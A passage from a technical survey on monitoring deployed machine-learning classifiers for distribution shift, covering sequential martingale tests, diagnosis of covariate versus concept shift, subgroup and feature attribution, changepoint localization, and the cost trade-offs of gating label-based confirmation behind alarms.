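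IUPM estimates the chance $p$ that its prediction for an input is correct, and measures the uncertainty as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When the average uncertainty of a batch exceeds 0.1, IUPM requests labels for the most uncertain half of the batch. For example, the average is 0.1 if one input in five has a 50% chance of being correct and the rest are certain. The true labels replace the inherited ones, and later batches inherit from them.

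The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points.

| Data and gradual change | ATC | IUPM without new labels | IUPM with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of points, rotated | 43.5 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Two crescents of points, rotated | 36.8 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits, rotated | 48.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, average of seven distortions | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

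Following the shift in small steps was not enough on the clusters, where nearly all the accuracy came from the new labels. The labels helped little on the photographs, and they made the estimate slightly worse for changes in contrast.

A more realistic test used American school yearbook portraits. The classifier learned to predict gender from portraits taken from 1930 to 1934 and was then tested on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy fell sharply from 1966 and partly recovered by 1996. Koebler and colleagues suggest that it fell because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. Of the methods compared, only IUPM produced estimates that followed the fall, but it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

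Choosing uncertain inputs also saved labels. On the crescents, IUPM used 10 rounds of labeling when it selected the most uncertain inputs and 23 when it selected inputs at random, and the estimates were about equally accurate. But each round still requires labels for half a batch, which is a lot for an operator who can get only a few.

The error limit covers only the estimate made without new labels. Koebler and colleagues give no guarantee for the estimate after labeling, and one would be difficult to give because IUPM requests labels only for inputs it is uncertain about. Suppose these are half of the inputs, and the classifier is right on 70% of them and 85% of the rest, so its accuracy is 77.5%. The labeled half alone would give an estimate of 70%, so IUPM combines the new labels with its estimate for the other half. But if the inherited labels put accuracy on that half at 99%, the combined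 estimate is 84.5%, and the new labels can't correct it because none of them come from that half.

To correct such errors, every input needs some chance of being labeled. Cao gives a formula for this case. If input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ of being labeled and a predicted error of $m(x)$, the monitor replaces its true error $L$ with

$$\widetilde L=m(x)+\frac{R}{p(x)}\bigl(L-m(x)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the monitor labels the input and 0 otherwise. The average of $\widetilde L$ is correct even if the predictions $m(x)$ are poor. If the confident half had a 10% chance of being labeled, each labeled input there would count ten times.

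Very small labeling probabilities make the correction too noisy to use. Cao tried a fixed rule that labeled 0.5% of reference inputs on average, favored inputs with a high predicted error, and gave every input at least a 0.05% chance of being labeled. A single label could then have a weight of 2,000, so the monitor could place only tiny bets. It raised no alarm within 200,000 inputs in any of the 1,500 runs on South Dakota, West Virginia and Montana, while ordinary random labeling with the same type of corrected errors raised an alarm in 854 of those runs.

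## Finding the cause after an alarm

After a correct alarm, the operator still has to decide whether to repair the data pipeline, recalibrate the classifier, retrain it or withdraw it. Diagnosis can mean several things, most of which require labels from production.

| What the diagnosis identifies | Labels from production | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of shift | Needed to detect concept shift | Recalibrate after a label shift; reweight old examples and retrain after a covariate shift; retrain on new labels after a concept shift |
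| Faulty pipeline step | Not needed if the pipeline records its operations | Repair the step |
| Features behind the change | Needed if their relation to the label changed | Correct or add a feature, then retrain |
| Subgroup harmed | Needed | Retrain or withdraw the classifier for that group only |
| Share of the loss due to each change | Needed, except for faults the operator can simulate | Decide which change to deal with first |

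A single diagnosis seldom determines the right response. In the streaming example, a diagnosis of concept shift could mean either a failed join or a real change in why users cancel, and only the second calls for retraining. Withdrawing the classifier makes sense when the loss is too large to tolerate while the operator finds the cause or collects enough new labels.

### Telling concept shift from covariate shift

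Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, diagnose the kind of shift with two test martingales, the records of a bettor's wealth described earlier. One watches only the inputs. The other watches how well the model's predictions fit the true labels. Both run from the start of deployment:

1. The input martingale scores each new input by its distance from its nearest neighbors among earlier inputs.
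2. Once the label arrives, the outcome martingale scores how far the label lies from the prediction.
3. Each martingale ranks the new score among earlier ones. The share of scores at least as high is the conformal p-value $p$, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.
4. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on unusually high scores uses $\epsilon=-1$, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45.
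5. If the input martingale passes a threshold, the outcome martingale starts to adapt. From then on, reference examples count in its ranking according to importance weights.

Suppose a hospital starts receiving more young adults, a group already represented in the sepsis model's reference set. Reweighting makes young adults count for more in the comparison set, so the new scores no longer look unusual and the outcome martingale stays low. If the hospital instead receives patients much older than any in the reference set, no weights can produce a suitable comparison set, and the martingale rises. It also rises if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, because the label rule has changed.

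| Input martingale | Outcome martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift detected |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift |
| High | High | Extreme covariate shift |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

The third diagnosis, concept shift, is uncertain because a high outcome martingale means that the label rule has changed or that the weights are wrong. If the inputs and the label rule change together, as they probably did between California and South Dakota, both martingales can rise and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift. A label shift can have the same effect. The diagnosis also requires the input martingale to stay low, but it may be low only because too little evidence has accumulated so far.

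In tests on a medical-expenditure survey, Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift after 500 production inputs. An ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. They also induced concept shifts on three datasets. WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 labeled inputs for medical spending, 190 for bicycle rentals and 173 for superconductors, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the error-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The models in all three tasks predicted numbers rather than classes.

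WATCH has an easier task in that comparison because it only has to detect a change in the relation between predictions and labels, while the other test has to detect an increase in errors. A concept shift that made labels easier to predict could also set off WATCH. For the diagnosis, Prinster and colleagues show the paths of the two martingales averaged over 200 runs. The averages follow the expected patterns but do not show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

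An operator who buys labels only after an alarm cannot run WATCH as published, because the outcome martingale needs labels throughout. Late labels also delay the diagnosis.

The bettor's expected wealth stays constant under the null hypothesis only if each p-value is independent of the earlier ones. The first four versions of the paper stated that the p-values are always independent when the weights are correct, but a counterexample with three observations shows that they may not be. The fifth version adds the assumption of bag sufficiency, which means that, given the collection of past observations, the next one does not depend on the order in which they arrived. The researchers found the error while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The covariate-shift test in WATCH meets the new assumption, so its experimental results remain valid. The guarantee still requires exact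 weights, although in practice a classifier has to estimate them.

### A diagnosis without labels: the taxiing aircraft

If an operator knows which faults are likely, unlabeled signals can sometimes distinguish them. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centerline. A neural network estimates the plane's distance and angle from the centerline. The researchers either added noise to the images, to imitate a degraded sensor, or moved the plane to a new airport.

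They expected sensor noise to change mainly the images, and a new airport to change both the images and the plane's path, so one martingale monitored the images and another monitored the estimates of distance and angle. Each used a small neural network to distinguish recent data from older data. A correct guess multiplied the martingale's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so 13 correct guesses in a row were enough to reach the alarm threshold of 100. The matching martingale raised an alarm after an average of 15 steps for sensor noise and 22 for the new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier method.

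The experiment also measured how much a wrong diagnosis worsens the estimates. The correct response was to replace the sensor in the first case and to retrain with more weight on recent data in the second. The wrong response in each case was the correct one for the other. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates.

| Cause | Before the shift | No response | Ordinary retraining | Wrong response | Correct response |
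|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | 0.170 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.170 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing a working sensor at a new airport barely helped. When the sensor was degraded, retraining on its images recovered some of the loss, but much less than replacing it did.

The two signals are less distinct than this design implies. When Hindy and colleagues let the monitors keep running in a later test, each kind of shift eventually set off both martingales, so the diagnosis depended on which one rose first. The order gave the right diagnosis in every trial for sensor noise and for the new airport, and in 89% of trials for a third martingale designed to detect changes in brightness. An unexpected fault could set off the same monitors in any order. Like other monitors that don't use labels, these miss a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged.

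### Dividing the loss between inputs and label rule

When several things change together, how much of the accuracy loss is attributed to each depends partly on how the calculation is set up. For example, the earlier classifier is correct for 95% of type A inputs and 60% of type B. If type B grows from 10% to 50% of inputs in production, and a new label rule lowers accuracy on type B to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 24 points, from 91.5% to 67.5%.

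Changing the inputs first lowers accuracy by 14 points, to 77.5%, and the new label rule then lowers it by another 10. In the opposite order, the label rule lowers accuracy by only 2 points, because type B is still rare, and the change in inputs lowers it by another 22. Neither order is more correct, since part of the loss occurs only because both changes happened.

Shapley values average each change's contribution over all possible orders of making the changes. Here they attribute 18 points of the drop to the inputs and 6 to the label rule. Haoran Zhang and colleagues used Shapley values in 2023 to attribute a performance loss to separate parts of the process that generates the data. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) object that this requires a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and that operators seldom have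 one.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address another difficulty. To change only the inputs, one needs the old error rate on the new inputs, but some of those inputs may never have occurred in the reference set. Their method, DISDE, compares the old and new label rules only on inputs that are common in both sets. With $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the densities of reference and production inputs, it defines a shared distribution $M$ with density

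$$m(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the classifier's error rates on input $x$ under the old and new label rules. The rise in error then has three parts:

$$R_T-R_S=\bigl(\mathbb E_M[r_S]-\mathbb E_S[r_S]\bigr)+\mathbb E_M[r_T-r_S]+\bigl(\mathbb E_T[r_T]-\mathbb E_M[r_T]\bigr).$$

The first part is large if production contains more of the inputs that the classifier already often got wrong. The second part measures the change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The third part is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the reference set.

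As in importance weighting, a second classifier provides the weights, which here make both labeled sets, reference and production, resemble $M$. An example gets more weight the more it looks like data from the other set. These weights vary less than importance weights. In the example, a type-B reference input gets about 2.3 times the weight of a type-A one, compared with nine times under importance weighting.

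The three parts in the example are 3.7, 4.1 and 16.2 points. The table compares the ways of dividing the same loss.

| Method | Due to inputs | Due to label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 14 | 10 |
| Change the label rule first | 22 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 18 | 6 |
| DISDE | 19.9 | 4.1 |

An operator should therefore use such a division to decide which repair to try first, not to estimate how much accuracy each repair would recover. Cai and colleagues also warn that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary.

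Tests of DISDE on census data used constructed shifts, so the true cause of each accuracy drop was known. One model predicted whether people in West Virginia had a job, without using education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in the label rule. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training labels from Maryland. As in the earlier lending example, a missing variable had made a change in the population look like a concept shift.

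In two other tests, the reference set had too many people aged 25 or under. In the first, it contained nobody older, and DISDE attributed most of the loss to new or rare inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In the second, it contained some older people but too few, and DISDE attributed more of the loss to known hard inputs. Reweighting the existing examples and retraining raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These cases support the proposed link between diagnosis and response, but each has one dominant cause, unlike many real shifts.

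The method can also compare representations of the same data. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image network trained to make its internal features look alike across old and new images. The features contributed less to the loss, but their relation to the labels became much less stable, and the network did no better than an ordinary one. The same calculation measures the effect of label shift when the label replaces the inputs.

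### Which subgroup is affected?

A large drop in accuracy for one group of patients can occur even when average accuracy barely changes. If accuracy falls by 20 points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for the rest, the average falls by only two points. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a pair of tests that look first for such groups and then for the variables that explain their drop in accuracy.

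The operator first chooses the smallest group size worth considering and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy within a group. SHIFT then tests separately whether a change in the inputs or a change in how labels depend on the inputs has caused a larger drop in any group of at least that size. If so, it tests whether a change involving only a few variables could account for the drop.

Searching for the worst group and measuring its loss on the same data would exaggerate the problem. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the operator has 100 labels from each. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 78%. SHIFT avoids this by finding a candidate group in one part of the labeled data and testing it on another.

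Finding a small affected group still takes many labels. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues changed the label rule in only one group and drew 8,000 labeled examples from before the shift and 8,000 from after it. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, while two general tests for shift detected it in 26% and 6%. When they changed the inputs instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs.

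When SHIFT tests an explanation, its null hypothesis is that a proposed set of variables explains the loss. It lists every set for which it cannot reject that hypothesis, so the list can include wrong explanations and is a starting point for investigation. If the true explanation is among the candidates, the list will include it at least 95% of the time with large samples. Wrong explanations are harder to reject with a small sample, so less data can produce a longer list.

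A model that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital than at the academic hospital where it was trained, and 15.4 points less accurate in a group that made up 41.8% of patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for the loss, through both the inputs and the label rule, was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected this fault in the data, the loss due to the inputs was no longer statistically significant.

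They also studied a model that predicted public health insurance coverage, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. The researchers compared retraining for everyone with an update limited to the affected group and those variables. They measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a covered person above an uncovered one:

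| Model | All people | Group harmed by the move | Group harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 59.0% | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0% | 67.3% | 41.8% |
| Updated for the affected group | 74.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

The targeted update had the best results in each column, but the differences between the two updates are uncertain. In the last column, the 95% confidence intervals are 25% to 59% for general retraining and 47% to 84% for the targeted update. The evidence is clearer that both updates improved on the original model.

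### Which features explain a concept shift?

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the features whose relation to the label has changed. One approach would be to train a new model on production data and compare it with the old one. But with few new labels the new model would be inaccurate, and the comparison would confuse its errors with real changes. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model and learns only a correction:

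$$g\bigl(\mathbb E_T[Y\mid X]\bigr)=h(X)+\phi(X)^\top\delta.$$

For two classes coded as 0 and 1, $\mathbb E_T[Y\mid X]$ is the new probability of class 1, $g$ converts it to log-odds, and $h(X)$ is the old model's prediction on that scale. The terms in $\phi(X)$ are usually the features, and $\delta$ contains a correction for each term. A penalty on the size of the corrections sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero ones identify the features whose effect on the prediction needs to change. For example, if the old model gives a patient a 50% risk, lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces the risk to 27%.

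The old model may already have been wrong on the reference data, and with a simple correction those errors would look like concept shift. One variant of SGShift therefore learns two corrections, one shared by both periods and one for production only. Another adds artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, which have the same correlations as the originals but no additional information about the label. It selects a feature only if the feature is clearly more useful than its copy. This limits the expected share of false discoveries, provided the copies are accurate.

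Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of medical records with simulated labels, so they knew which features had changed. They measured the chance that a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one. When only a few features had changed, the knockoff variant averaged 0.86 to 0.99 across the datasets, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best of three other methods. It still averaged at least 0.82 when more than 60% of the features had changed. On one dataset, 100 new labels were enough to find over half of the changed features at a 5% false-positive rate, and 500 were enough to find over 85%.

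Real data comes with no list of the features that changed, so Lyu and colleagues checked how many features the correction needed to recover 90% of the lost performance. On the medical data, it always needed fewer than a third of the features. In each of 87 cases where an income model did worse in another US state, the correction needed fewer than half, and often fewer than 5%. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the loss on the medical data.

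These results show that a small correction can often restore performance, but the selected features may not have caused the change. A selected feature may be a proxy for an unrecorded cause, as job title might be for self-employment in the lending example. When SGShift was applied to COVID-19 hospitalizations before and after the Omicron variant, its top feature was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly linked to hospitalization. This agrees with medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. An operator would need similar outside evidence before treating a selected feature as the cause.

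Without labels, an operator can still check whether the classifier's use of its features has changed. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls this change explanation shift. For each prediction, Shapley values measure how much each feature raised or lowered the classifier's output. A statistical test then compares these values between old and new data. For example, a churn classifier that once relied mainly on payment history might now give most of its warnings because of low activity. Shifts in features that the classifier ignores do not affect the result. But the Shapley values depend only on the inputs and the classifier, so they cannot show which features now relate differently to the true label.

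### Population change or pipeline fault?

The same recorded inputs can come from a changed population or a faulty pipeline, and the classifier's accuracy can be very different in the two cases. Suppose that in the reference set, 20% of the streaming service's users have no recorded activity. Of these users, 60% cancel, compared with 10% of the rest. A classifier that predicts cancellation only for users with no recorded activity is 84% accurate on this set.

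In production, 60% of users have no recorded activity. If these users really have stopped listening and behave like the earlier inactive users, accuracy is

$$0.6\times60\%+0.4\times90\%=72\%.$$

But if a failed join has erased the activity of half of all active users, 40% of the production batch consists of active users recorded as inactive, and the classifier is right about only 10% of them. Accuracy is then

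$$0.2\times60\%+0.4\times10\%+0.4\times90\%=52\%.$$

Importance weighting gives 72% in both cases. It triples the weight of the inactive reference users and assumes that everyone with a recorded zero is equally likely to cancel. Optimal transport matches each production record to a similar reference record and copies the reference record's label. There are too few inactive reference users to match all the new zeros, so it matches many of those zeros to active users and gives 52% in both cases. Each method's estimate is correct only when the actual cause is the one the method assumes.

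Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with a real churn dataset and simulated shifts. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1.

| Shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, either method did worse than simply reporting the old score. When both changes occurred, so did both methods.

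Counterfactual model testing uses records that the pipeline keeps about its own operations, such as whether each join succeeded. The operator reproduces the observed faults on the labeled reference set, for example by erasing activity for the same share of users. Importance weights, computed only from features or records that the faults have not affected, then adjust for the change in population. Without needing new labels, the operator can run the classifier on the altered set to estimate its current performance, and run it again without one of the faults to estimate how much performance repairing that fault would recover. In the example with the failed join, the first run would give 52% and the second 84%, so repairing the join would gain 32 points.

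Tests on 15 datasets combined natural differences in population with six kinds of simulated fault. Reproducing both the faults and the population change generally gave the most accurate estimates. On a group of 12 datasets with missing values, its F1 estimates were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. Accounting for the population also improved estimates of the gain from a repair in every reported comparison.

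In a 12-week simulation of the churn service, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the join with user profiles failed for many records, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly, while correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity table would have lowered F1, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not explain.

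The main tests assumed the operator had already identified every fault. When four faults occurred together and the operator knew only some of them, the estimates were less accurate. The method also assumes that the relation between true features and labels has stayed the same, so it cannot rule out a concept shift in the population.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping how data flow from the outside world through the pipeline and the model to the final decision. To find the faulty step, the operator looks for one whose output has changed although its inputs have not. For example, if activity features have shifted but the raw event counts have not, the fault is probably in the calculation between them. If the raw counts have also changed, the operator checks for faults in collecting them and for outside causes,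 such as a service outage. Shapley values can help when several steps have changed. The paper illustrates the idea with an invented example and leaves its evaluation to later work.

### Why the data behind the alarm can mislead

Measuring a drop in accuracy from the same data that raised the alarm tends to exaggerate it, because those data were singled out for their low measured accuracy. The earlier test with 250 labels raises an alarm if measured accuracy is below 86.9%. If true accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%, the test raises an alarm about 30% of the time. In those cases, measured accuracy averages about 85.6%, so the two-point drop appears to be 4.4 points. The exaggeration is smaller for larger drops, which the test detects more often. If true accuracy has fallen to 85%, the measured drop averages 5.8 points when there is an alarm, instead of five.

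The lower bound from a confidence sequence remains valid when the alarm fires. The measured error rate can still be too high, and so can the estimated effect of a feature or subgroup that the operator chose because it looked bad in the same data.

The start date of the change is uncertain, and a wrong estimate can make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If half of the labeled examples in a batch assumed to be new come from before the change, a 20-point drop looks like a 10-point drop. Retraining on that batch would also teach the classifier a mixture of the old and new label rules.

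Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, study how to estimate the starting time after an alarm. Let $T$ be the true start and $\tau$ the time of the alarm. The aim is a set $C$ of possible starting times that satisfies

$$P(T\in C\mid \tau\ge T)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee covers only alarms that come after a real change, because a false alarm comes before the change and no set of past dates can contain its start. Many monitors are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. For a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising one to $\zeta$, an unconditional guarantee of $(1-\alpha)(1-\zeta)$ is possible. With $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ both at 5%, the set contains the true start at least 90% of the time.

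That paper's methods require some knowledge of the distribution before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove this requirement by testing every possible starting time $t$ up to the alarm. If the change really began at $t$, all the data from $t$ onward come from the new distribution. If it began later, they mix old and new data, and a martingale like those in WATCH can detect the mixture. A second martingale runs backward from $t$ to check whether the earlier data are also a mixture, which would mean that the change began before $t$. Each test rejects $t$ if its wealth exceeds

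$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\hat r_t},$$

where $\hat r_t$ estimates the chance that the monitor would still be running at time $t$ if nothing had changed. With $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is 20 if the monitor would certainly still be running and 40 if the chance is one half. A higher threshold keeps more dates in the set, to allow for the fact that the monitor might have stopped earlier.

The operator can treat data from before the earliest remaining candidate date for the change as old, and data from after the latest one as new and suitable for retraining. The method assumes a single abrupt change, so it does not suit gradual drift, which has no single starting time. It also assumes that the order of the data carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. The method needs labeled records to locate a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

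The exaggeration remains even when the date is known. The most reliable remedy is to use the data that triggered the alarm only to choose which causes, features and subgroups to investigate, then measure their effects on a random sample of inputs that arrive after the alarm. If waiting would do too much harm, the operator can reserve a random part of the incoming labels before any alarm and exclude it from both the monitor and the search for causes.

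## When running the second stage only after an alarm pays off

A gated system runs a monitor on every check and a second stage, such as confirmation with labels or a diagnosis, only after an alarm. If the monitor costs $c_1$ per check, the second stage costs $c_2$ per run, and a share $a$ of checks raises an alarm, the average cost per check is

$$c_1+a\,c_2.$$

Running both stages on every check uses $c_1+c_2$, so running the second only after an alarm saves an average of $(1-a)\,c_2$ per check. An operator should calculate this separately for compute, labels and staff time, because a stage that needs little compute may still use hundreds of labels or an afternoon of an engineer's time. All three savings depend on the alarm rate, and most alarms are false when real drops are rare.

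### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an operator checks a classifier once a day for 1,000 days, and accuracy is down by more than the tolerance on 10 of them. The monitor has 80% power, so it raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 days. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990 days, or about 50 days. The alarm rate is 5.75%, and the precision of the alarms (the share that are real) is only about 14%.

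The second stage in this example has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. We assume that its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, both on days with a real drop and on days without one.

| | Real drops | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After the second stage | 7.2 | 2.5 | 74% |

Precision rises from 14% to 74%, but overall power falls from 80% to 72%, because the second stage rejects some real drops.

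Odds make the calculation easier to adapt. Before any alarm, the odds of a real drop are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alarm is 16 times as likely on a day with a drop as on one without (80% against 5%), and confirmation is 18 times as likely (90% against 5%). The odds after both are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times16\times18\approx2.9,$$

or 2.9 real drops for every false one. If drops were ten times as rare, precision would be 1.6% after the monitor and 22% after the second stage. Such rarity is plausible for daily checks. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting deaths in hospital could remain effective for over a year after training.

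A stricter monitor also has higher precision but misses more drops. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods with five common detectors on census income data. Correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. The next table shows this trade-off for the 1,000-day example, assuming the monitor's test statistic follows a bell curve that shifts by a fixed amount when accuracy falls.

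| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Monitor's power | Alarms | Real drops confirmed | False confirmations | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 16 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 5% | 80% | 58 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 74% |
| 20% | 95% | 208 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 46% |

The loosest setting detects the most accuracy drops but runs the second stage 13 times as often as the strictest. This is practical for an operator with plenty of labels, but probably not for one whose engineers must investigate every alarm.

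### When one shift misleads both stages

The rise to 74% depends on independence. Suppose 20 of the 50 false alarms come from a single benign shift that lasts 20 days, and the second stage wrongly confirms a drop on 18 of them. It also wrongly confirms about 1.5 of the other 30. That leaves 7.2 real drops and 19.5 false ones, so precision rises from 14% to only 27%.

A second stage that re-examines the inputs or the classifier's confidence tends to repeat the monitor's mistakes, because it relies on the same evidence. Measuring accuracy on a random sample of newly labeled inputs avoids this.

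Labels can also mislead if a model provides them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies products based on language models, where a cheap model scores every output and a stronger model, the judge, scores a sample. The operator treats the judge's scores as the truth. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores may fall even though the product is as good as before, and collecting more scores from the same judge would only confirm the false alarm.

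Li addresses this by having the judge regularly score a fixed set of examples labeled by people. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In tests with a stricter prompt for the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. An operator who uses a model to label a classifier's inputs could check that model with a similar set.

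### When gating saves compute

Gating saves the following share of the compute that both stages would use if they always ran:

$$\frac{(1-a)\,c_2}{c_1+c_2}.$$

The table applies this to the alarm rate of 5.75%, counting the monitor's compute as 1.

| Compute for one diagnosis | Both stages always | Gated | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | 47% |
| 20 | 21 | 2.15 | 90% |

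When the diagnosis takes only a fifth as much compute as the monitor, running it only after an alarm saves at most 17% of the total compute. The operator may as well run it on every check, and will then have earlier results to compare with when an alarm comes.

Waiting for an alarm before running the diagnosis is worthwhile only when the diagnosis uses labels or staff time, or produces spurious findings. With a 5% false-positive rate, a daily diagnosis would report about 50 problems on days without a drop, compared with 2.5 if it ran only after alarms. A simple compromise is to run the diagnosis every day, store the results, and show them to engineers only after an alarm.

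Some diagnoses take little extra work because they use information the monitor already keeps. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tracks calibration and keeps a histogram of how predictions compare with outcomes. It can raise an alarm when calibration improves or worsens, and the histogram helps an engineer tell which.

If the second stage can detect drops on its own, the operator should also consider using it without the monitor. Gating takes less than that only if $c_1+a\,c_2<c_2$, or

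$$\frac{c_1}{c_2}<1-a.$$

At an alarm rate of 5.75%, the monitor must cost less than 94% of the second stage. Most published designs put the cheap step first and easily meet this condition. In Li's system, a score from the cheap model costs \$0.000195 and one from the judge costs \$0.00156, a ratio of 0.125. If the judge scores $S$ of $L$ outputs, the cost relative to having it score all of them is

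$$0.125+\frac{S}{L}.$$

Li compared sampling outputs at a fixed rate with raising the rate as evidence of a drop accumulates. Sampling a fixed 30% of outputs cost 43% as much as scoring all of them and missed the simulated drop in 28% of runs. Raising the rate with the evidence cost 21% to 28% as much as scoring all outputs, but generally took longer to detect a drop. For very faint drops, it did no better than a fixed rate with the same budget.

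*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses faults in small aircraft from flight recordings, using two networks, the first of which takes more computation. The first network detects whether a flight shows a fault and needs 3.82 billion operations. The second runs only on flagged flights, classifies the fault as one of 19 types, and needs 2.58 billion operations.

About half of their test flights were faulty, but they note that more than 95% of real flights are usually normal. If 5% are faulty, the published precision and recall imply that the first network would flag about 23% of flights. Gating would then save about 31% of the compute. A smaller network that Wei and colleagues also tested would save much more:

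| First network | Operations (billions) | Faulty flights flagged | Normal flights flagged | Average operations with gating (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one they chose | 3.82 | 83% | 19% | 4.4 |
| Smaller alternative | 0.74 | 86% | 26% | 1.5 |

The alternative finds slightly more faults using about a third of the compute, but it also flags more normal flights. Wei and colleagues consider a missed fault far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

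Their second network also has no "no fault" class, so it assigns a fault to every flagged flight, including the normal ones, and cannot remove false alarms. If 5% of flights were faulty, only about 18% of the flights it diagnoses would have a fault. An operator who wants higher precision needs a separate step to confirm that a flagged flight has a fault.

### Labels and staff time

Labels and staff time usually justify gating more clearly than compute does. By the calculation used earlier for confirmation, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 90% power and 5% false positives takes about 360 labels. Suppose each investigation also takes an engineer four hours. Over the 1,000 days, the totals are:

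| | Every day | After each alarm | After each confirmed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for confirmation | 360,000 | 20,700 | – |
| Staff time for diagnosis | 4,000 hours | 230 hours | 39 hours |

Running the label test after an alarm, before engineers investigate, reduces the number of investigations from about 58 to about 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each label takes. The test uses 20,700 labels to save 191 hours of work, or about 108 labels per hour saved. Labeling takes longer than the investigations it avoids if a doctor needs two minutes for each label, but probably not if customers provide labels by confirming a transaction.

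Running the label test every day and acting on it alone would find 9 of the 10 drops instead of 7.2. Over the 1,000 days, this would take about 339,000 more labels and produce 47 more false confirmations. If the operator acts only when both stages agree, running both every day uses the extra labels but leads to the same decisions as running the label test only after an alarm.

The operator needs a common unit to compare staff time with missed drops. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sets the cost of one wrong prediction at 1 and expresses the costs of an alert, a retraining and a return to the previous model in that unit. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions a day and a drop lowers its accuracy by 10 points. The drop then causes 1,000 extra errors a day. If investigating an alarm costs as much as 200 errors, 50 false alarms cost as much as leaving the drop in place for 10 days.

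A diagnosis can also save labels by preventing unnecessary retraining. *What Changed?* (2026) compared policies for responding to alarms, in which each retraining used 2,000 labels.

| Data | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SEA (concept shift) | 86.7% | 91.7% |
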